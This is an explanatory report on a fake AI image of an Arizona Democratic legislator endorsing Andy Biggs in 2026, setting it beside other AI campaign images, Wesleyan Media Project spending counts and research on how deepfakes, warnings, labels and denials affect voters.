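- Mark Finchem, a state senator from Prescott, posted pictures of Secretary of State Adrian Fontes in handcuffs and before an angry judge. Both posts asked for donations, and only one had a clear AI label.
- Finchem also posted a red-eyed, cartoonish picture of Stephen Richer, the former Maricopa County recorder. Richer made it his profile photo and remarked that Finchem had said deceitful things about him before AI existed: "Now he just gets to depict it."
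- John Kavanagh, the Senate majority leader, built a website with AI pictures of his primary opponent, Robert Wallace. They drew on Reddit posts about psychedelics and reincarnation that Wallace had allegedly written. Wallace said he found it hilarious.

Richer and Wallace could treat the pictures as jokes because few viewers would mistake them for photographs. Austin could not easily have dismissed an ordinary picture of someone holding a campaign sign as a joke.

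Rick McCartney, a Democrat running for Congress in the 1st District, appeared to be the first Arizona candidate to generate a whole advertisement with AI. The ad included a shirtless, heavily tattooed Donald Trump. McCartney said his team deliberately added a disclosure and chose unbelievable images to mock the flood of AI content without deceiving anyone. He also planned campaign signs showing an AI version of himself in boxing gloves.

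### The Kari Lake demonstration

Arizona's best-known political deepfake before 2026 was a video the Arizona Agenda newsletter made in 2024 to warn people about the technology. In it, a fake Kari Lake urged viewers to subscribe to the newsletter for "hard-hitting, real news", then told them that the video was a deepfake and that the technology would soon be much better. The Hill reported that Hank Stephenson, the reporter who wrote about the project, called such fakes "terrifyingly easy" to make.

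The video is more like the Austin image than most attack advertisements are, because it showed Lake giving praise rather than confessing or making a gaffe. Lake had not agreed to recommend the newsletter, and she demanded in her letter that it take the video down within 24 hours. But the script included a notice to viewers that the video was fake, while no account of the Austin posts mentions one.

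### Invented supporters

In 2024, Trump posted an AI image of Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, with a false claim that she had endorsed him. He posted it alongside pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, some of them apparently also made with AI. Swift had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020 but had not yet endorsed anyone in 2024. The original creator had labelled some of the "Swifties" pictures as satire, according to Michigan Public's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024), a republished NPR report.

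When asked whether he feared a lawsuit from Swift, Trump said other people had made the images and he knew nothing else about them. The Turning Point activists could say the same if someone sent them the picture of Austin. The episode also shows how a joke can become a false endorsement when someone else reposts it without the original label.

Swift's support would have been valuable because she is famous. Hardly anyone outside Mesa would change their vote because of Austin's name, so the value of the Biggs picture came mainly from the word "Demócratas". Austin also had to rely on news coverage to respond, while Swift could reach a huge audience directly. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris that September in a post that mentioned the fake images.

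Earlier in 2024, BBC journalists had found Trump supporters sharing AI images of him surrounded by smiling Black voters who did not exist. A conservative radio host in Florida had made one of them. Like the Austin image, these pictures suggested that a Republican was winning over a group that usually votes Democratic. The Spanish slogan on the Biggs sign suggests that its makers had Hispanic voters in mind. Unlike in Austin's case, nobody could come forward to say that the Black voters' faces were theirs.

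Daniel Wong's 2026 video of grateful Black "supporters" in Fort Bend County, Texas, used the same method. Crockett, a Democrat seeking her party's Senate nomination, used it in a milder way in an advertisement released on 8 February, which ended with her standing among dozens of people. The Texas Tribune reported that a Gemini check indicated Google's AI had made this final image, in which some of the faces and bodies were blurred. Critics objected on social media. Her campaign replied that the advertisement had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but did not address whether it used AI.

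Crockett's crowd exaggerated how many people supported her but did not attribute that support to anyone in particular. She had supporters in Texas and could have filmed some of them. The Austin image was more deceptive because it implied something that Austin's record contradicted.

AI images of crowds also make it easier to dismiss real crowds as fake. In 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd at one of her rallies.

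### How much AI advertising there was

The most detailed counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. In *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the group counted $137 million in AI advertising. Rogelberg reports that this covers 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, through 11 October. The group found less than $50,000 in spending on AI advertisements in the 2024 campaigns.

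The $137 million is an estimate of what sponsors spent on the advertisements, not on AI. A video could count because it showed a deepfake of an opponent or because it used a generated clip of a handshake instead of stock footage.

The researchers find these videos by searching for advertisements with AI disclaimers, following reports from news outlets and the tracking firm AdImpact, and confirming suspicious material that their own staff flag. They use AdImpact's estimate of the spending on each video, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The earliest figures below come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the October breakdown comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

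| Report published | Advertisements | Spending | From Republican sponsors | From Democratic sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

AI advertising clearly grew, but some of the increase came from better searching, because the group's staff had only just begun coding advertisements in May. Better searching may also explain part of the fall in disclaimers. Labelled advertisements are the easiest to find, so an early count will tend to overrepresent them. For the same reason, the true share without a label is probably higher than the 73% found in October.

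The total had reached $187 million by 12 November, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a brief Nieman Lab item that credits the journalism institute Poynter. The item does not explain how the total was calculated. If the figure continues the Wesleyan series, sponsors spent another $50 million or so in the final weeks.

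### Why the Austin posts are missing from the totals

The Wesleyan group counts advertisements on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms. Nothing suggests that anyone paid to promote the Austin posts, so AdImpact would have no record of spending on them, and including them would not have changed the spending total. Deleted posts are even harder to count, because researchers can find them only if someone saved a copy or wrote about them.

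The same gap in the group's tracking leaves out many of the other images described here, including ordinary social media posts like Blackman's. It also leaves out some paid material, such as the AI picture of Joseph Chaplik, which appeared on billboards and street signs that the group doesn't track.

Unpaid social media posts can still lead to a state investigation. OPB (2026) reported that Oregon's Secretary of State's Office investigated whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who lost a congressional primary, broke the state's AI disclosure law with videos he posted.

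Researchers probably undercount invented supporters even in paid advertising. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, said his team could catch "obvious deepfakes" but missed subtler uses. As an obvious example, he cited a Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats the back of a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash. A few generated faces at the back of a rally are much easier to overlook. The totals therefore show that AI advertising became common in 2026, but not how common images like Austin's were.

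### Republicans and Democrats

Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the advertisements in the October count and 88% of the spending. Republicans also outspent Democrats on advertising in general, but by a much smaller margin. In Senate races from 28 September to 11 October, advertisers spent $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats, so Republicans had about 58% of the two-party total.

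Deck puts the Republican share of advertisements at 90% by November. That is hard to reconcile with the October count if both come from the same list, because raising the share from 81% to 90% in a few weeks would have taken nearly 200 more advertisements, all Republican. The 90% may instead be a share of spending, or come from a different way of classifying sponsors.

Travis Ridout, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI more because their voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to it. He thinks Trump's support for the industry also helps. Cost may matter too, as Republicans said AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

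Ridout's explanation may hold for AI in general, but it fits deepfakes of opponents less well. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Agreement that broad must include most Republicans. They may tolerate such deepfakes in practice despite their survey answers, or they may not regard an obvious caricature as deception.

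The party split also depends on what the researchers can detect. If Democrats mostly used AI for backgrounds and crowds while Republicans used it for obvious attacks, the count would exaggerate the difference. Crockett's advertisement shows that Democrats made such images, but one example doesn't establish a pattern, and the researchers would miss subtle Republican uses too. Missed crowd scenes also wouldn't easily explain a gap as wide as 81% to 12%.

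## Do false endorsements change votes, and do denials and labels undo them?

False endorsements probably change few votes, and denials and labels undo only part of any effect the endorsements have. No known experiment has tested a faked endorsement by a little-known politician from the other party. The closest evidence comes from studies of genuine endorsements, of corrections, and of deepfakes in which someone confesses to misconduct or accuses someone else. This evidence suggests that the image of Austin could easily have fooled people who saw it but is unlikely to have won Biggs many votes.

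### Why support from the other party might persuade

Voters learn little when a Republican legislator endorses a Republican candidate, because nearly all Republican legislators do. A Democrat who endorses a Republican risks losing friends, donors and perhaps the next primary, so voters may assume that the Democrat saw something unusually good in the candidate. The political scientist Randall Calvert modeled this idea mathematically in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). In his model, a person can learn more from an adviser with a known bias than from a neutral one, because advice that goes against the bias is a strong signal.

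Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that Biggs would govern in a way many Democrats could accept. The table uses invented figures to show how different events should change that estimate. For each event, the voter multiplies the starting odds, 3 to 7, by the ratio of the two percentages in the middle columns to get the new odds.

| What the voter sees | Chance of this if Biggs is acceptable | Chance of this if he is not | New estimate that he is acceptable |
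|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican legislator endorses Biggs | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| A Democratic legislator endorses Biggs | 4% | 0.5% | 77% |
| A picture of a Democratic legislator endorsing Biggs, when there is a 5% chance that someone would fake one if no real endorsement existed | 8.8% | 5.5% | 41% |

A fake works when voters take the picture for a real endorsement and raise their estimate to 77%. Voters who allow for fakes are harder to mislead, but they also give less weight to real endorsements from Democrats who cross party lines.

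Voters may also attribute a surprising endorsement to something else, such as a grudge or the promise of a job. Committed Democrats might decide that the endorser was never really a Democrat.

### Evidence from real endorsements and corrections

Newspaper endorsements offer a way to test the effect of endorsements outside the laboratory. In *Media Bias and Influence* (2011), Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. Readers became more likely to support the endorsed candidate, but a left-leaning paper's endorsement of the Democrat had less influence than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper.

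That fits Calvert's model, but a newspaper explains its endorsements, and its readers have had years to judge its reputation. The image resembling Austin offered only a face and a slogan, and most Arizonans had never heard of Austin.

Adam Berinsky found in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017) that unexpected sources also help with corrections. He tested ways of rebutting false rumours about Barack Obama's health law, including the claim that it would set up "death panels". A rebuttal from a Republican could persuade people whatever their politics, because a Republican had a political reason to let that rumour stand. Berinsky also found that repeating a rumour could make people more likely to believe it.

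By this reasoning, Biggs would have been the best person to disown the image, because Republicans would have found it harder to dismiss a denial from their own candidate than one from Austin, a Democrat. His campaign told KJZZ only that it was not connected to the posts, which did little to correct the false impression.

Even honest campaigning changes few minds in a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and the party label beside a candidate's name outweighs most of what a campaign can tell them. Arizona's governor's race had party labels, a sitting governor and heavy advertising, so a single picture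 was unlikely to have much effect.

The result is an average, so it does not rule out an effect on a small group of undecided voters. A surprising endorsement might be more persuasive than an ordinary leaflet, but it would have to be far more persuasive to make a visible difference statewide.

### Latino voters and Spanish-language misinformation

Latinos in the United States who relied on Spanish-language social media were more likely to believe false political stories than those who relied on English-language social media, according to *How Reliance on Spanish-Language Social Media Predicts Beliefs in False Political Narratives amongst Latinos* (Marisa Abrajano and colleagues, 2024). This is a correlation, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how long they have followed American politics. Still, fewer fact checks appear in Spanish, which could leave false stories unanswered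 for longer.

Corrections work when they reach people. In *Latino-Targeted Misinformation and the Power of Factual Corrections* (2023), Yamil Velez, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that factual corrections of false claims aimed at Latinos made Latino respondents' beliefs more accurate.

Austin's denial may not have reached the people the slogan was written for. KJZZ, the Arizona Republic, Lookout and Copper Courier reported it in English, but it is unclear whether any of Phoenix's Spanish-language broadcasters covered the dispute. A lack of Spanish coverage may not have mattered much, because many Hispanic voters in Arizona follow the news mainly in English. However, someone who saw the picture in a Spanish-language group chat would have been less likely to see the denial.

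Neither study tested endorsements or AI images, and there is no direct evidence that "Demócratas por Biggs" persuaded Latino voters more or less than the English version did.

### Whether deepfakes deceive more than other falsehoods

The best-known test, Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that political deepfakes are no more deceptive than other fake media. The researchers made new deepfakes of politicians with a professional actor. They ran two survey experiments in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from Lucas's university, WashU.

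In the first experiment, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren in one of several forms. The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, while fake audio deceived 44% and text 42%. The video made people feel slightly more negative about Warren than the audio and text did, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. It did not hurt her significantly more than an ordinary attack advertisement.

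This suggests that the activists might have misled nearly as many people with a written post claiming that a Mesa Democrat supported Biggs. AI let them illustrate the claim quickly, but the picture may have added little to its credibility. Generators have improved greatly since 2020, so a current fake could be more convincing than the Warren video, but better pictures would not remove people's doubts about the claim itself.

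In the second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. They did worst on the least dramatic one, in which Hillary Clinton appeared to make an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, which only 21% identified correctly. They did best on a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, which 89% got right. WashU quotes Lucas as concluding that a deepfake becomes less credible as the event it shows becomes more controversial.

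The Austin image is much closer to the Clinton clip. A person smiling beside a campaign sign is an ordinary sight in September of an election year, and a viewer would need to know Austin's record to find it surprising. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (2025), by Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, examines the related question of how far a deepfake can depart from a politician's real positions before people reject it. Viewers know a lot about a senator or president that they can compare a deepfake with, but most know nothing about a state representative.

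Party loyalty affects such judgments too. In the second experiment, people were more likely to doubt genuine footage that made their own side look bad or the other side look good. Half of the Republicans thought a real clip of Obama hinting to Russia's president about a deal after the election was authentic, compared with 20% of the Democrats. When the researchers showed a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, 81% of Republicans accepted it, compared with 58% of Democrats.

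If the same pattern holds for endorsements, Republicans would have been the most willing to believe that Democrats were backing Biggs, and Democrats the least. That would have limited the picture's value, because most Republicans were going to vote for Biggs anyway. It might still have encouraged them by making his support look broader than it was.

A deepfake also has to be seen to affect votes. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached few people and that the accounts posting the most of them had small followings, while accounts with many followers shared few. It identified individual fabrications credible enough to pass as evidence as a greater concern, and the Austin image fits that description. The two activists' follower counts are unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether their posts had a typical reach.

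### Warnings that only partly work

People can keep using information from a deepfake even after learning it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* with two invented characters. One was a local official who admitted taking a bribe while being secretly filmed in a bar, and the other was a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat.

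Before the video, some participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or no warning. The researchers then asked whether the person was guilty and why. The table gives the share of participants who watched the deepfake, judged the person guilty and based that judgment on the video.

| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
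|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 2022 (175 participants in all) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Official, 2023 (275 participants) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Influencer, 2024 (223 participants) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |

When slot machine noise hid the official's confession, only 10% to 12% of viewers thought the video showed he was guilty. So the specific warning removed roughly half of the deepfake's effect in the 2023 experiment. Disbelief in the warning may explain part of the result, but not all of it, because half of those who accepted that the influencer's video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

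The researchers acknowledge an important weakness in the experiments. The official and the influencer were fictional, so participants may have treated the deepfake as part of a story and answered according to the plot. They also had no true answer to find elsewhere. Arizona voters could look up Austin's record or read the denial, and they had no reason to treat the election as a story.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with larger samples. It reports two experiments in the United Kingdom, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then saw a deepfake of a woman accusing a local politician of being the driver. A warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in judgments of his guilt in the first experiment and 6% in the second, after allowing for the other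 factors tested. Warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video.

In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the woman as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, a warning and the bad reputation cut the deepfake's effect only by about half, compared with its effect on unwarned viewers who were told she was a respected doctor.

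Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep believing a false accusation because it explains something that happened. When an accusation about a car crash is withdrawn, for example, the crash has no explanation. Correcting the Austin image leaves nothing unexplained, since a voter who learns that activists posted a fake to help Biggs knows where the picture came from and why. That is a reason to expect a correction to work better here than in the experiments.

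They also think warnings may work better when a deepfake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done. The image contradicted Austin's politics, but few people outside Mesa knew enough to notice. News reports could give readers that background by describing Austin as a progressive, as Gomez did.

Other research separates what people believe about a fake from how they feel about its target. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with American and Dutch participants in which fact checks made people less likely to believe fabricated videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week anyway. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), however, concludes that fact checks can reduce the harm.

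Austin might have suffered less than the targets in these videos. The image showed a lawful act that many Arizonans approved of, so the main risk was that Democrats would feel betrayed, and those Democrats were also the people most likely to trust Austin's denial.

### Labels on political advertisements

A label appears with the image, so it can reach people who may never see a later denial, and it can help them remember what was false. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 participants watched labelled videos of real and fabricated statements by President Joe Biden and later had to tell them apart. Republicans found the fabricated statements more believable than Democrats or independents did. Participants who found the fabricated statements more believable were also worse at telling them from the real ones.

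Believing a message less does not always weaken its effect, though. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which AI labels reduced belief in online posts but hardly changed how willing people said they were to engage with them. In another study they cite, warnings did not make political messages tailored to individual readers significantly less persuasive.

Labels can also hurt the candidate who uses them. In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues (2024) found that viewers thought less of a candidate whose advertisement carried a disclaimer. That may discourage deceptive uses of AI, but it also gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off, especially where the penalty for doing so is as small as Arizona's.

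A label would make most false endorsements ineffective, but a viewer scrolling quickly might miss a small one. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and they expect labels in actual use to have less effect.

General warnings about deepfakes could also make voters doubt real pictures, not only fake ones. In the 2023 experiment with the corrupt official, the general reminder made people less willing to judge him guilty whether the video was real or fake, even though it did not make them more likely to think the deepfake was fake.

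### The liar's dividend and Austin's denial

That general doubt helps politicians who want to escape genuine evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises several studies that measured it. Their full paper, *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

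Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The response either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or urged supporters to rally against hostile opponents and media. Both approaches raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent.

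The false denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The experiments did not test still images like the one of Austin, which fall somewhere between the two. People's trust in video may have declined since then, as convincing fakes have become common.

Clark and Lewandowsky found that a false claim of fakery can make people less likely to believe even a video. When they told some participants that the genuine recording of the official was a deepfake, 65.8% of them judged him guilty from the video, compared with 89.7% of those who saw it without a warning. The same false warning made little difference for the influencer (78.9% versus 83.3%), so the effect may depend on the video or the audience.

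The liar's dividend is also a problem for honest politicians. If guilty and innocent politicians both say "that's AI", voters can learn very little from the words alone. Austin was almost certainly telling the truth, but a sceptical Republican had heard similar denials from politicians who were not. Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that "Americans are losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true", a trend he thinks AI makes worse. That scepticism could extend to a newspaper's report of a denial.

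Besides issuing a denial, Austin cited AI-image detectors and threatened legal action. A politician with something to hide would have more reason to avoid making that threat, since a lawsuit could reveal the original photograph. A sworn statement would have made lying even riskier.

### What platforms' rules would have required

The platforms that carried the posts are unknown, and the largest services have different rules for such images. They revise these rules often, so the versions described here, from 2023 to 2025, may not be in force in September 2026.

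Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in 2024 that it would generally label AI-generated media and leave it online unless it broke another rule, such as the ban on voter interference. Meta could add a more prominent label to material with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. In 2025 it replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate.

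X, where Community Notes began, also prohibits synthetic media that is likely to deceive people and cause harm, and it can label or remove such posts. The company has a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as harm, and a picture of someone holding a campaign sign is unlikely to be a priority.

TikTok's 2023 rules applied most directly to the case. They required labels on realistic AI content and banned endorsements that used synthetic media of a public figure. A state legislator probably counts as a public figure, so posting the Austin image on TikTok would have broken the ban even with a label.

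No report on the posts mentions a platform label, a Community Note or a decision by a platform to remove them. A note would have been slow to appear, because X makes one public only after enough users who usually disagree have rated it helpful. A note on a picture about a governor's race, seen by a modest local audience, may never attract enough raters. Spearing and colleagues observe that platforms increasingly depend on their users to flag misleading and AI-generated content. In this case, the person in the picture and local journalists flagged it.

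### What can be said about this image

The image could change a vote only if someone saw it, believed it was real and thought better of Biggs because of it. That person also had to be undecided enough to care and still be influenced by it on polling day. Each condition reduces the number of people affected. To use invented figures, if 50,000 people saw the posts, 40% believed them and 1% of the believers changed their vote to Biggs, he would have gained 200 votes. The true audience could have been far smaller.

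The timing also made a lasting effect less likely. The posts were gone by 18 September, more than six weeks before the election, and in the experiment that PsyPost describes, feelings caused by deepfakes mostly faded within days. The printed signs had more opportunity to persuade because drivers passed the same slogan every day. If voters came to believe that many Democrats supported Biggs, the signs are a more likely cause than the picture.

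News coverage complicates the estimate. KJZZ, the Arizona Republic, 12News and other outlets reported on the image to audiences that probably included many people who had never seen it. These people learned of the image and the denial together, much like the participants who read a specific warning before watching a deepfake. Most would have understood that the image was fake, though Berinsky's work suggests that repetition alone can make a false claim feel familiar.

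The coverage also kept the story in the news after the posts disappeared. Swarner's item appeared on 30 September, at least 12 days later. Readers may have thought less of Turning Point or Biggs as a result, in which case the image could have lost Biggs votes. Nobody appears to have polled Arizonans about this.

The election result cannot show whether the image changed votes. Biggs might have won slightly more or slightly fewer votes without it, and the posts appeared alongside the signs and millions of dollars' worth of advertising. To isolate the image's effect, researchers would have had to show it to some randomly chosen voters and not to others.

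Such an experiment would also need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in support for Biggs, assuming support near 50% and the usual 5% significance level. Each group would be nearly seven times the size of the whole sample Barari, Lucas and Munger used. A smaller experiment could still measure whether people believe the picture, whether it makes Biggs seem more moderate, and how much of either effect remains after people see Austin's denial.
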